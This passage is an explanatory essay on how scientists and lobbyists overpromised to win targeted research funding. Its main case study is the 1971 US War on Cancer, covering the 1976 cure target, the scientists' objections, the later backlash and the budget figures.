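# Overpromising to win targeted research funding, and what it cost in credibility

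## Targeted research funding, promises and credibility

Targeted research funding is money that a government or other funder sets aside for one named goal, such as curing a disease or building a particular kind of machine. Governments have funded research on cancer, computing, nanotechnology and the brain this way since the 1970s. To persuade them, scientists, officials and lobbyists made large promises about what the money would buy. A common worry is that when the promised cure or machine fails to arrive, legislators and the public stop believing the field, and the money goes elsewhere. This causal claim is plausible, but checking it requires careful attention to what people said, what they knew when they said it, and why budgets later rose or fell.

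### Ordinary grants and targeted money

The difference is easy to see at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. Much of the work it supports begins with a scientist's own idea, which the scientist writes up as a proposal for other scientists to review. According to NIH's guide for new applicants, the proposal competes for the same funds as all the others, unless the agency has announced that it is reserving money for a specific purpose. Only about 13% of research project applications succeeded in 2025.

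In targeted research, an NIH institute picks a subject, reserves money for it and publishes a call, usually a "request for applications". *Targeted Research* (2020), an entry in the National Cancer Institute's dictionary of terms, includes the reserved money in its definition and describes investigator-initiated research as the opposite. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, lets applicants choose their own project within the topics in the call.

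The balance between the two routes shifts with policy. BioCentury's *NIH grants for targeted research on the rise* (2015) put the targeted share of NIH research project grants at 30% in fiscal 2014, up from 23% a year earlier. The agency has recently moved the other way. Its deputy director Jon Lorsch (2026) reported in *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape* that the number of open calls of all kinds fell from over 800 to under 500 during 2025. He explained that narrow calls can keep researchers from proposing unexpected ideas. Some had also drawn few or no applications.

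Naming a research priority does not fund it. NIH now posts "Highlighted Topics" to tell researchers what interests it, but NIH's *What Are the Differences Between Highlighted Topics and Funding Opportunities?* (2025) cautions that the agency may or may not have dedicated money for them. Likewise, a president's speech about beating a disease is not targeted funding until someone appropriates the money.

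Grant applicants write for reviewers who know the field and can discount enthusiasm. The big national programmes, however, begin when a legislature or government agrees to pay for one goal. Most legislators can't judge whether a line of research is promising, and they have to weigh it against hospitals, roads and tax cuts. A specific benefit lets them tell voters what the money is for, and a date lets them check on the programme later and gives them a reason to spend this year instead of next.

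President Lyndon Johnson's *Statement by the President Following a Meeting To Review Goals* (1966) announced a review of "the targets and the timetable" for victories over disease, at a time when NIH was spending more than $800 million a year on research. Johnson wanted to know what knowledge the money bought and what the "payoffs" were in healthy lives. Congress later took a similar approach to Alzheimer's disease. A 2011 law set up an expert panel, and the resulting national plan aimed for effective treatment and prevention by 2025. Congress then asked NIH for a special budget with milestones towards that date. In the first of these budgets, NIH (2015) estimated that it could use an extra $323 million in fiscal 2017.

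Demands like these reward people who can name a benefit and a date for it. The Wilson Quarterly's *Great Expectations* (2010) describes how competition for funds has the same effect.

### Hopes, forecasts, targets and commitments

In December 1969, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer asked in a newspaper advertisement, "Why don't we try to conquer cancer by America's 200th birthday?", which fell in 1976. The committee was proposing an attempt, not promising a cure by that date, but a reader in a hurry might remember the question as a promise.

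Software managers have had to sort out a similar muddle. Steve McConnell, in *Demystifying the Black Art of Software Estimation*, separates three things:

- an estimate, which is a prediction of how long a project will take or what it will cost;
- a target, which is a statement of a desirable objective;
- a commitment, which is a promise to deliver something defined, at a specific level of quality, by a certain date.

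McConnell writes that executives who ask for an "estimate" are often asking for a commitment, or for a plan to hit a target. A target can be desirable, even mandatory, without being achievable. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005) reviewed textbooks and research papers on software estimation and found that specialists also frequently used the term "effort estimate" without making clear what it meant.

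Most people would call McConnell's estimate a forecast. Describing research politics requires one more category, the hope, because so much campaigning for research is expressed as wishes.

| Kind of statement | Cancer version | What it means if 1976 passes without a cure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hope | "Why not cure cancer by 1976?" | The wish did not come true |
| Forecast | "Cancer will probably be curable by 1976" | The forecaster was wrong, perhaps reasonably |
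| Target | "Our goal is a cure by 1976" | The programme missed its goal |
| Commitment | "We will cure cancer by 1976" | The speaker broke a promise |

In practice people mix wishes and forecasts, sometimes in the same sentence. Mary Lasker, the campaigner who founded the Citizens Committee (National Library of Medicine, *Cancer Wars*), spoke of getting "final answers in this decade, preferably by 1976" in an oral history that Columbia University later published (Lasker 2006). "Preferably" expresses a wish, but "final answers in this decade" could be read as a forecast.

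A target can also come with a forecast. In *Remarks at the Signing of the Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965*, Johnson (1965) declared the worldwide eradication of malaria and cholera an American goal, with no date. That alone is a target, but he then promised that goals would be "realistic" as well as ambitious, which is a claim about how likely they were to be achieved.

Grammar alone can't settle whether a message is a forecast. The 1969 advertisement asked a question, but it also included a leading cancer specialist's assurance that a cure was close, so readers could fairly have taken it as a forecast. It makes sense to classify the whole message by how its audience would have understood it.

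### What makes a claim an overpromise

An overpromise is a public claim about results or dates that was stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it. If a scientist studies the evidence carefully and gives a vaccine a 70% chance of working within five years, its failure does not discredit the scientist, because sound forecasts of that kind fail three times in ten. But someone who guarantees a cure on a hunch has overpromised even if the cure arrives on time.

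American securities law offers a partial analogy. Under the U.S. Code, investors who sue over a company's failed forecast generally lose if the company labelled it as a forecast and attached meaningful cautions, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. In a case about Omnicare, a pharmaceutical services company, the Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. But Justice Elena Kagan also wrote, according to the ABA Journal, that investors may reasonably take an opinion to convey something about how the speaker formed it. If the speaker's real basis was different and the speaker left that out, the opinion misleads.

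Kagan's point applies well to science. A legislator who hears a famous oncologist say "I believe we are close" will assume that the belief rests on something solid, such as trial results. But the requirement of knowing falsehood is a poor fit, because it would excuse everyone who overpromised sincerely.

Nearly all scientific claims go beyond the evidence to some degree. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) argues that whether an exaggeration is inappropriate depends on two judgments, both partly about values. The first is what the audience needs from the communication. Reviewers of a grant proposal can check its claims, so some salesmanship there may be harmless, but the same words may mislead policymakers. The second is how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

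Intemann treats exaggerating danger as a separate error, alarmism, and warnings of danger can reasonably require less evidence. In 1998 the biologist Patricia Hunt traced damaged eggs in laboratory mice to BPA, a chemical that had leached from their plastic cages and water bottles. She later warned the public, and industry representatives called her warnings alarmist. The evidence of harm to people was thin, but manufacturers were putting BPA in baby bottles. Anyone who thinks a possible grave harm to infants justifies acting early will not call Hunt's warnings exaggerated. People in AI safety, the research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, both promise solutions and warn of disasters, and it would be a mistake to hold their promises and warnings to the same standard of proof.

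If Intemann is right, judging a claim "stronger than the evidence" will never be a purely factual matter, and some cases will stay arguable, though many won't. The most useful evidence is usually what other informed people said at the time. If specialists with the same data were openly doubtful, or if the speaker was much more careful in technical papers than in front of a committee, the public claim was probably too strong.

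### Showing that a broken promise cost something

To judge whether an overpromise had consequences for anyone, we need to know who made it, what researchers had delivered by the promised date, and whether anyone then lost money, authority or trust.

It matters who makes a promise, because the people who make it are often not the people who have to keep it. A lobbyist may offer a cure that no laboratory scientist would have offered. The scientists may suffer for it anyway, because the members of a field share a reputation, and one member's claims can raise or lower it for everyone. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* makes this argument about industries, using European chlorine companies as its case. It describes an industry's reputation as increasingly a "weak link" public good. Economists use that term for a good whose quality depends on the worst contributor,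 such as a dyke, which protects a town only as well as its lowest stretch. Research fields may differ from chlorine companies, because a legislator might be able to tell one overpromising laboratory from the rest.

Whether a research program delivered depends on how its results compare with the wording of its promise. Discoveries it didn't promise may well justify the spending, but they don't make the original claim true.

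Backlash is public criticism that cites the gap between what someone promised and what researchers delivered. A credibility cost is money, authority or trust that someone lost because of the broken promise. Critics can attack a programme for years while its budget grows, so backlash should not be mistaken for a cost. The mistake is easy to make because angry articles are much easier to find than the reasons for a budget decision. Loss of trust is the hardest loss to establish. Intemann argues that hype gives people good reason to distrust scientists even when nobody believed the hype. That argument concerns what people would be justified in thinking, and surveys or testimony are needed to find out whether their trust fell.

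Money is easier to trace, but budgets fall for many reasons. A cut is evidence of lost credibility only if the people who controlled the money cited the broken promise, or if the cut was larger than general budget pressure explains. In March 2013, for example, automatic federal spending cuts took 5%, or $1.55 billion, from NIH's budget, and NIH had to apply the cut evenly across its programmes. The automatic cuts would fully explain a 5% reduction in a programme's budget that year, but if the programme had shrunk by 20%, the other 15 points would need explaining.

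An unusually deep cut is weaker evidence of lost credibility than a funder's stated reason, because a programme can also lose money when its work is finished or a new administration has other priorities. Relying on these two kinds of evidence will also miss some losses of credibility, since officials may lose faith in a field without saying so, or let its budget grow more slowly than it otherwise would have.

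For example, a national plan under an act of Congress promised to meet a target for Alzheimer's by 2025. In July 2024, Senator Susan Collins (2024) conceded in a Senate speech, *Alzheimer's Disease*, that the country would miss it, though by then there were drugs that acted on the disease itself. She defended the date as a way to spur research and "instill hope", and asked colleagues to extend the programme to 2035.

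The U.S. Congress passed both laws unanimously. One of them, the *Alzheimer's Accountability and Investment Act*, deals with the yearly NIH budget estimate. According to the Alzheimer's Association (2025), an advocacy group, federal funding for Alzheimer's research has risen more than sevenfold since the 2011 law, to over $3.8 billion a year. The target date slipped, but the funding continued. It is doubtful that the target was an overpromise, since NIH had said publicly in 2015 that no treatment had been conclusively proved to prevent or delay the disease. The funding figures don't show whether patients and families lost trust.

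### Five programmes

The same questions apply to five other programmes. President Richard Nixon and Congress launched the War on Cancer with the National Cancer Act of 1971, after Lasker and others had lobbied for an all-out effort to find a cure. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began Strategic Computing in 1983 to build machines that could see, reason and understand speech. President Bill Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to fund work on matter at the scale of molecules. Some enthusiasts expected the field to produce a molecular assembler, a machine that would build objects by placing molecules one by one. President Barack Obama announced the BRAIN Initiative in 2013 to record how brain cells work together, and linked it to the search for treatments for disorders such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy. In the same year the European Commission began funding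 the Human Brain Project, whose founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, proposed to simulate a human brain on a supercomputer.

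## The promise of a cancer cure and the National Cancer Act

The US government funded cancer research long before the War on Cancer. Congress founded the National Cancer Institute in 1937 and by 1970 was giving it nearly $200 million a year. Between 1969 and 1971, a small group of campaigners around Mary Lasker persuaded Congress and the president to spend far more and to make a cure a national goal.

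Lasker was the widow of an advertising executive who had died of cancer in 1952. She had lobbied for medical research since the 1940s, mostly in private, through powerful friends in Washington. In *Cancer Crusade*, a history of the Act that draws on more than sixty interviews, Rettig (1977) explains that Lasker needed a new approach because NIH's budget had grown more slowly since fiscal 1968, her main allies in Congress had died or retired, and Richard Nixon had replaced Lyndon Johnson, on whom she had relied.

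Mary Lasker found the approach in a 1968 book by Solomon Garb, a Denver doctor. Garb thought researchers already had enough leads and the country should pursue them the way it ran the space programme, with a clear goal, a great deal of money and an independent agency. In her oral history, Columbia University Libraries' *Mary Lasker* (2006), she praised the book as "lucid and intelligent" and spoke of starting with at least $600 million, about three times the National Cancer Institute's budget.

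### The advertisement of December 1969

On 9 December 1969, less than five months after the first moon landing, Lasker's group bought a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* headlined "Mr. Nixon: You Can Cure Cancer". The advertisement also ran in the *Washington Post*. The group signed it as the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer and gave the address of Lasker's charitable foundation. Luke Quinn, a retired air force colonel who lobbied for Lasker and the American Cancer Society, wrote the text. He told readers that the country's top cancer researchers did not doubt that science could find the "final answer" to cancer. He suggested that the disease could be as rare as polio by the US bicentennial in 1976. A coupon at the bottom let readers ask Nixon for more research money.

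Sidney Farber, a past president of the American Cancer Society, made the strongest claim. Quinn quoted him as saying, "We are so close to a cure for cancer." Farber said the country lacked only the will and the kind of money and planning that had gone into the moon landing.

Farber had some grounds for optimism. In the late 1940s he had discovered that drugs called antifolates could hold back acute leukaemia in children. Median survival was about four months before drug treatment. By the early 1970s it had reached three years at many clinics, and some children had lived more than five years with no sign of the disease. But leukaemia is a cancer of the blood. Almost 90% of human cancers were carcinomas, the solid tumours that start in the skin and the linings of organs, and surgery was still the best treatment for most of those, if doctors caught the tumour early. Quinn's own figures don't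 support Farber's claim either: drugs could cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer and produce temporary remissions in 17 more.

Given the evidence in 1969, "so close to a cure" was an overpromise, though probably a sincere one. Farber was already arguing in 1952 that laboratory research was far ahead of what doctors were giving their patients, and he seems to have believed it all his life.

### Congress names the year

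Lasker also needed a senator, so she went to Ralph Yarborough, a Texas Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for health. Yarborough remembered cancer researchers testifying years earlier that a billion dollars a year would reveal the cause and cure of cancer within a decade. So some scientists had also forecast a cure within a set time, well before Quinn wrote his advertisement.

In March 1970 Yarborough proposed a Panel of Consultants on the Conquest of Cancer. He told the Senate he would ask the panel what the country had to do to achieve cures for the major forms of cancer by 1976. The Senate agreed in April to set up the panel. Quinn persuaded a friend in the House, John Rooney, to introduce a resolution declaring the conquest of cancer a national crusade "to be accomplished by 1976". Rooney was a useful sponsor because he was one of the most feared budget cutters in Congress.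 Both houses passed a slightly amended version that summer with no votes against it.

A resolution of this kind expresses an opinion and provides no money, so it is best read as a target. Still, no branch of government came closer to promising a cure by 1976. Rettig is scathing about it, writing that nobody in Congress, the National Cancer Institute, the American Cancer Society or the new panel called the language preposterous, and that the scientific community also kept silent.

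### What the panel promised

The panel had 26 members, half of them doctors or scientists and half lay people. Lasker helped choose most of them. To head off opposition from the White House, she and the philanthropist Laurance Rockefeller picked several Republican businessmen, including Elmer Bobst, a drug company executive and one of Nixon's closest friends. Benno Schmidt, who ran a New York investment firm, was chairman, and Farber began as co-chairman.

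Schmidt presented the report to Yarborough's committee on 4 December 1970. The panel wanted Congress to take the National Cancer Institute out of NIH and make it an independent National Cancer Authority, modeled on NASA. It also wanted a national plan for cancer research and a budget that would rise from $230 million in fiscal 1971 to $400 million the next year and to between $800 million and $1 billion by 1976.

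The panel gave a date for the money but was vaguer about when a cure would come. It proposed that the new agency's legal mission be to conquer cancer "at the earliest possible time", and it warned against underestimating the difficulty.

The scientific part of the report was more cautious still. The panel's scientists finished it nearly two months after the members had settled the main recommendations, and one of its editors later said they had "mashed it together". The scientists listed about a hundred promising areas of research, but acknowledged that nobody had confirmed a viral cause of any human cancer and that more extensive surgery was unlikely to bring major advances. Rettig thinks a close reader would have found a history of small steps, with no breakthrough that justified doubling the budget in a year. He found no sign that Congress examined this part of the report closely.

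Farber made the panel's most easily checked claim in Senate testimony on 10 March 1971. He said doctors could raise the cure rate from one-third of patients to one-half if every patient received the early diagnosis and treatment already available at the best centres. By "cure" he seems to have meant five-year survival, which about one patient in three achieved. The American Cancer Society expected some 650,000 new cases a year, so this improvement would have meant roughly 100,000 more five-year survivors from each year's patients.

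This was a far better claim than the one in the advertisement. It required no new discovery, it rested on results that good hospitals were already getting, and anyone could later check it against survival figures. But because it was about access to medical care, it was a rather weak argument for a NASA-style agency for cancer research. Farber then went further and predicted "vast inroads" against the disease in "a relatively short period of time".

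### Nixon takes up the cause

In December 1970 Nixon's budget officials were planning another lean year for medical research. The White House changed its mind partly because Schmidt, Bobst and other Republican members of the panel pressed Nixon and his advisers to back a cancer programme. The other reason was that Senator Edward Kennedy, whom Nixon's staff saw as a possible opponent in the 1972 election, was about to take over the Senate's health subcommittee and introduce the panel's plan as a bill, S. 34. According to Rettig, the staff did not want Kennedy to get ahead of the president on such a popular cause.

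In his State of the Union address on 22 January 1971, Nixon asked Congress for an extra $100 million to fund "an intensive campaign to find a cure for cancer". He called for the same kind of concentrated effort that had split the atom and taken man to the moon.

The administration soon acknowledged that the comparison was poor. In February, Nixon's science adviser, Edward David, told medical school leaders that Apollo and the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, were not reliable blueprints, and that results might take 10, 20 or even 50 years. A few days later, Nixon told Congress that the moon landing had been a technological challenge, whereas most medical research still needed new scientific breakthroughs. He still repeated the comparison in May, in *Statement Urging Congressional Action To Implement a National Cancer Program*.

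### The scientists' objections

Rettig writes that NIH and most biomedical scientists opposed the Act. They objected mainly to the independent agency, though some of their arguments also counted against any promise of a quick cure.

The most basic argument was that nobody understood cancer well enough to engineer a solution. John Cooper, president of the Association of American Medical Colleges, told Kennedy's subcommittee on 9 March 1971 that medicine had nothing like the body of theory behind the space programme and the atomic bomb. Earlier that day, Senator Claiborne Pell had asked the administration's witnesses whether the country would have conquered cancer if it had spent as much on the disease over the past ten years as it had on reaching the moon. "Absolutely no," answered Robert Marston, the director of NIH. He said that, given what was known ten years earlier, "we would have put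 the money in the wrong areas."

It is risky to separate research on one disease from the rest of biology if nobody knows where the answer will come from. Marston pointed out that virologists, immunologists and cell biologists across NIH were doing work relevant to cancer, often for other reasons. Critics also expected every other disease lobby to ask for its own agency. The next day, the medical director of the American Heart Association testified that his organisation would want one too.

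Scientists also worried about who would choose the projects. NIH relied on panels of outside scientists to judge proposals, and its former director James Shannon feared that a separate agency would leave the choice to "uncritical zealots", advertising experts and empire builders.

The panel began to split. Its best-known scientist, the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg, withdrew his support for the separate agency in March, and Schmidt later disclosed that Lederberg had never attended a meeting. Henry Kaplan, a Stanford radiologist who had attended many meetings, publicly opposed the agency in April. The American Association for Cancer Research also declined to endorse a separate agency, although its president sat on the panel.

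Almost none of these critics opposed the money. Cooper's association "wholeheartedly" endorsed an intensive attack on cancer at the scale the panel had proposed. The panel's central claim was that science had opened major new opportunities against cancer. Many knowledgeable scientists privately thought this was false, but Rettig found that the bill's opponents did not challenge it at the hearings. He suspects they thought they couldn't win the argument politically. They may also have hoped that new money for cancer would help the rest of medical research, as Lasker's earlier campaigns had.

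### A newspaper column and three votes

By late March the separate agency was in trouble, with only three members of Kennedy's subcommittee clearly supporting it. On 20 April 1971, the advice columnist Ann Landers gave a whole column to S. 34. She asked why a country that could put a man on the moon could not find a cure for cancer, and answered that it had never launched a national campaign and had spent its taxes on defence. She told readers they could help by writing "Vote for S. 34" to their senators.

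They sent 250,000 to 300,000 letters, according to estimates in mid-May, and later estimates were closer to a million. Senator Alan Cranston of California received 60,000 in five weeks. In early May the Citizens Committee reprinted the column as a full-page advertisement in newspapers around the country, with the names of the local senators. Republicans who had opposed the bill began to fear looking as if they were "in favor of cancer" and asked the White House for a way out.

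On 11 May Nixon proposed a Cancer Cure Program that would stay inside NIH but have its own budget and a director who answered to him. Schmidt helped negotiate a compromise, and Kennedy let the Senate pass it under the administration's bill number. The vote on 7 July was 79 to 1. Gaylord Nelson of Wisconsin, who cast the only vote against it, could see no reason for the new agency except "a kind of emotional commitment". Cranston shared many of his doubts but voted for the bill.

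Paul Rogers of Florida, who chaired the House health subcommittee, refused to rush. With help from Cooper's association, he drafted a rival bill that kept the institute within NIH. The House passed its version on 15 November by 350 votes to 5, and the two chambers settled their differences in December. The final Act kept the National Cancer Institute inside NIH but let the president appoint the institute's director, sent the institute's budget directly to the White House, and created a three-member President's Cancer Panel, with Schmidt as its first chairman. Nixon signed it on 23 December 1971.

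### Who promised a cure by 1976

In his main statements of 1971, Nixon did not promise a cure by 1976, though people often say he did. The May quotations come from his *Statement About Proposed Legislation To Establish a National Cancer Program* (1971), and the December quotations come from his *Statement About the National Cancer Act of 1971* (1971).

| Date in 1971 | What Nixon offered | What he said about timing |
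| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January | An extra $100 million, and more later if researchers could use it | No date |
| 18 February | A new cancer programme in the NIH director's office | Breakthroughs "often cannot be forced" |
| 11 May | An independent budget and a director answering to the president | A wait of "unknown and possibly anguishing duration" |
| 23 December | Federal will and federal resources | The rate of progress "cannot be predicted with confidence" |

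At the signing ceremony, Nixon promised "whatever is necessary" in funds and said he did not want to raise false hopes (Memorial Sloan Kettering, *Nixon signing NCA*). The Cancer Letter's *The War on Cancer*, written 54 years after the State of the Union address, also describes his promise as one of funding.

Nixon bears some responsibility for raising expectations of a cure. He named his proposal the Cancer Cure Program, and in May he told reporters that his personal involvement might "hasten the day that we will find the cure". A listener could reasonably conclude that a cure was coming and only its timing was uncertain. The moon comparison strengthened that impression, because President Kennedy had set a deadline for the moon landing and NASA had met it. But Nixon committed only to supplying money and attention. He described the cure as a hope and a goal, and he set no date for it.

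The 1976 date came first from Lasker's circle and then from Congress. Quinn raised it publicly as a question, alongside Farber's assurance that a cure was close, and Yarborough and Rooney made it an official target. The phrase "war on cancer" may have spread in a similar way, since Quinn had written of "the war against cancer" in the 1969 advertisement. The National Cancer Institute's *National Cancer Act of 1971* attributes the phrase to Nixon, but PBS NewsHour's *If It's Not a War on Cancer, What Is It?* (2011) notes that he did not call it a war when he signed the Act.

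Senator Jacob Javits, Kennedy's Republican co-sponsor, went further than the president, arguing in the Senate that scientists were close to "one final push" against cancer. When the *New York Times* attacked him for it in July, he replied that he had only paraphrased the panel's experts. In August, after the Senate had voted, thirteen scientists, five of them Nobel laureates, publicly accused him of misleading people about how near a breakthrough was.

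Most biomedical scientists had not promised that cancer would be cured by 1976, and many had spent a year fighting the people who popularised the idea. But they were slow to contradict it, and they wanted the money. Under the Act, NIH and the scientists it funded had to carry out the research.

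## The backlash against the War on Cancer and the promises that followed

The extra money for cancer research began in fiscal 1972, and scientists were soon complaining about how the National Cancer Institute spent it. The 1971 Act had created the National Cancer Advisory Board, with members appointed by the president, to oversee the institute. In March 1973 the board set up a committee to examine one of the institute's most ambitious projects, a search for viruses that cause cancer in people.

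### The Zinder report

The managers of the Special Virus Cancer Program wanted to find these viruses and develop vaccines against them, as researchers had done for polio. They specified the research they wanted and contracted laboratories to do it, instead of giving grants for scientists' own ideas. The programme was spending $42 million a year on 131 contracts, while the institute's other virology grants came to $7 million.

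Norton Zinder, a geneticist at Rockefeller University, chaired the committee, which reported in March 1974. It wrote that the programme "seems to have become an end in itself", and most of its complaints were about who got the money. According to The Cancer Letter's *Zinder Report Asks VCP To Switch Most Research To Grants*, contract reviewers generally held generous contracts themselves, and until June 1973 contractors often sat on the committee that judged their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically. Good virologists outside the programme could not get some of its laboratory materials.

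The committee thought the programme's managers had promised too much, though it did not object to the amount spent on virology and thought viruses probably did cause some human cancers. According to Rettig, it rejected the goal of a vaccine because scientists knew too little about how cancer arises to justify the comparison with polio. The managers replied that they had never expected a quick answer. Rorvik (1976), a journalist who also defended unorthodox treatments, wrote in the hostile article *Losing The War on Cancer* that Zinder himself doubted anyone would ever make an anticancer vaccine. If so, Zinder was too gloomy, because vaccines against hepatitis B and human papillomavirus now prevent many liver and cervical cancers.

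The advisory board adopted the report as its policy. The committee had wanted the institute to end every existing contract within three years and let other scientists compete for the money. The managers defended contracts as the only legal way to buy specified work, but they set up an advisory committee of scientists from outside the programme and a pool of 60 reviewers. They also required more than half of the reviewers at each meeting to come from outside NIH. By June 1975 the board members monitoring the changes broadly approved of them, and the institute had begun to tighten its review of other contracts.

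The programme's staff lost some authority, mainly because of conflicts of interest. The claims about vaccines were a secondary complaint, so it would be a stretch to attribute the loss to a broken promise.

### Watson and the word "sham"

The public attacks started with a dispute over basic research. In 1974 the Nobel laureates Arthur Kornberg and Salvador Luria appeared in an NBC television programme which charged that the War on Cancer was taking money from other areas of biology. A more damaging argument followed early in 1975, when the science writer Daniel Greenberg used the institute's own statistics to argue in the *Columbia Journalism Review* that cancer patients were surviving hardly any longer than in the 1950s. As Rorvik reports the figures, five-year survival had improved by about one percentage point each for lung and colon cancer and four for breast cancer.

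Then James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA and had served on the advisory board, joined in. On 6 March 1975 he spoke at the dedication of a new building at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The speech is archived as Wellcome Collection's *Running Too Fast?* (1975). The next day's *Boston Herald American* carried Loretta McLaughlin's (1975) story, *'War-on-Cancer' Is Called 'Sham' 'Wishful Thinking' by Nobel Winner*. Rorvik also quotes Watson as saying that the public was "being sold a nasty bill of goods" about cures.

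The advisory board met later that month, and its members were angry. Benno Schmidt, still chairman of the President's Cancer Panel, said he was "quite certain" that Watson had not said "sham". He remembered Watson using a different word at board meetings, one he "seemed to find more joyous". More seriously, Schmidt said in The Cancer Letter's *Environmental Emphasis Urged, Including New Role for Comp Centers* that he knew of nobody who had ever said a programme begun in 1972 would reduce death rates by 1975.

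This was a weak defence, because Congress's target date for conquering cancer, 1976, was only a year away. Edward Burger, another board member, called Greenberg's article irresponsible but conceded that the Act was bound to raise hopes of early results, and that criticism would follow.

Frank Rauscher, the institute's director, had a better argument. Greenberg's figures came from patients treated between 1964 and 1969, before the new money existed. Rauscher explained that a new treatment needs ten years or more to show up in national survival figures, because researchers have to test it on small groups and then persuade ordinary doctors to use it. He pointed to one leading hospital, M.D. Anderson in Houston, where the share of children alive and free of cancer after five years had risen from 25% to 50%.

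Rauscher was right about the delay, but that delay also meant that no discovery made with the 1972 money could have met the 1976 target.

The campaign's leaders became more careful. In his 1977 report to the president, Schmidt wrote that "we are, in truth, profoundly ignorant about the real nature of cancer" and declined to put a date on its defeat. Rettig was struck by how much Schmidt sounded like the opponents of the 1971 Act. He asked, without answering, whether the campaigners had politely deceived Congress or had not known how hard the problem was.

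### What happened to the money

The budget kept growing throughout the dispute. Rettig's figures for NIH, in millions of dollars, allow a comparison with the other institutes:

| Fiscal year | Cancer | Heart and lung | General medical sciences | Other research institutes and divisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | 233 | 195 | 160 | 595 |
| 1974 | 527 | 290 | 168 | 760 |
| 1975 | 692 | 325 | 187 | 840 |
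| 1976 | 762 | 370 | 187 | 882 |
| Growth, 1971–76 | 227% | 90% | 17% | 48% |

Congress had already set the 1975 budget when Watson spoke. It then gave the cancer institute 10% more for 1976 and another 7% for 1977, which brought the total to $815 million. These increases were much smaller than the 31% of 1975, and Rettig saw signs that Congress wanted a more modest pace. Some legislators may have lost a little faith, but the slowdown is poor evidence of lost credibility because the cancer budget still grew faster in 1976 than NIH's research budget as a whole.

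The institute also kept its special powers. In 1976 the Senate rejected a proposal to take away its right to send its budget request directly to the White House. A senior aide to Paul Rogers, the congressman who wrote the House version of the 1971 Act, told Rettig that "Cancer is carved in stone."

Scientists in other fields had the best claim to have lost money. Consumer prices rose by about 40% between 1971 and 1976, so the 17% increase for general medical sciences, the institute closest to basic biology, was a large cut in real terms. Schmidt protested, in The Cancer Letter's *National TV Attack on Cancer Program Gets Response From Schmidt*, that the cancer institute was itself paying for far more basic research, with its research grants tripling from $72 million in 1970 to almost $218 million in 1974. He admitted that he could not prove the cancer programme had not caused the cuts elsewhere.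 Even if it had, these scientists lost money because the promise of a cure had won funding for cancer research, not because anyone was punishing them for its failure.

The 1980s are harder to interpret. The National Cancer Institute's *Historical Budget Information* lists an appropriation of $1.664 billion for 1990, about twice the 1977 figure. But consumer prices had more than doubled, so the institute could buy about 5% less than in 1977, though still more than twice as much as in 1971. A headline in The Cancer Letter's *President's FY 1992 Budget Seeks $1.81 Billion For NCI* (1991) put the budget 6% below its 1980 level, which must also be adjusted for inflation.

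Around 1990 The Cancer Letter blamed federal deficits and the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a deficit-reduction law, for keeping budget growth at both the cancer institute and NIH below inflation. That can't fully explain the cancer institute's slow growth over the decade, because NIH's total appropriation rose from about $3.4 billion in 1980 to $7.6 billion in 1990, while the institute's rose only from $1 billion to $1.66 billion.

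So general budget pressure does not fully explain the institute's relative decline in funding. A loss of faith in the War on Cancer may explain the rest, but so may the large amount of new money Congress put into AIDS, which doctors first described in 1981. Congress may also have been correcting the uneven growth of the 1970s. The comparison is consistent with a loss of credibility in the 1980s, but it is weak evidence for one without appropriators who cited the missed cure as their reason.

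### Bailar and Smith's verdict

John Bailar, a biostatistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith, of the University of Iowa, published the most influential criticism, *Progress Against Cancer?*, in May 1986 (Bailar and Smith, 1986). They asked what 35 years of growing effort had achieved and showed that the answer depended heavily on which numbers one used.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure | Change |
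| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancer deaths, 1962 to 1982 | 278,562 | 433,795 | up 56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 people, 1962 to 1982 | 151.0 | 188.8 | up 25% |
| The same rate after age adjustment | 170.2 | 185.1 | up 8.7% |
| Five-year survival of white patients, relative to the general population, diagnoses of 1973 and 1978 | 46.8% | 49.2% | up 2.4 points |

They chose the third measure, age-adjusted mortality, which is the death rate a population would have if its mix of ages had stayed the same. This rate had risen slowly for decades, so they concluded that "we are losing the war against cancer", called the effort to improve treatment a "qualified failure" and recommended moving money towards prevention. They also asked why hopes had been so high, which makes their article a clear example of the backlash as well as a statistical analysis.

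They distrusted survival figures mainly because doctors were finding more growths that looked like cancer under the microscope but would never have killed anyone. Suppose 100 people have dangerous cancers and 40 of them survive for five years. If doctors also find 20 harmless growths and count them as cancers, 60 patients out of 120 survive. The survival rate rises from 40% to 50%, even though the same number of people die.

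Mistakes of this kind harmed patients. In The Cancer Letter's *A document in perspective*, the oncologist Otis Brawley describes a breast-screening project that Rauscher had praised in January 1975. A pathologist later reviewed 506 of the smallest lesions the project had found and determined that 66 were neither invasive cancer nor the early form confined to the milk ducts. Almost all of those 66 women had already been treated, usually with a radical mastectomy.

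Survival also mattered because Farber had claimed in 1971 that existing treatment could cure half of all patients. By the mid-1980s Congress was hearing that the country was about to reach 50%. Bailar and Smith pointed out that this figure left out nonwhite patients and was adjusted for deaths from other causes. Without the adjustment, 40% of white patients diagnosed in 1978 had lived five years.

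### How age adjustment works

Old people die of cancer far more often than young people, so an ageing country will have more cancer deaths even if its medicine is getting better. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the death rate in each age group by that group's share of a fixed "standard" population and adding up the results.

Here is an invented country with two age groups. All rates are deaths per 100,000 people.

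| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 65: share of population | 90% | 80% |
| Under 65: death rate | 50 | 40 |
| 65 and over: share of population | 10% | 20% |
| 65 and over: death rate | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| Overall rate, unadjusted | 145 | 242 |
| Overall rate, using Year 2's age mix for both years | 240 | 242 |
| Overall rate, using Year 1's age mix for both years | 145 | 141 |

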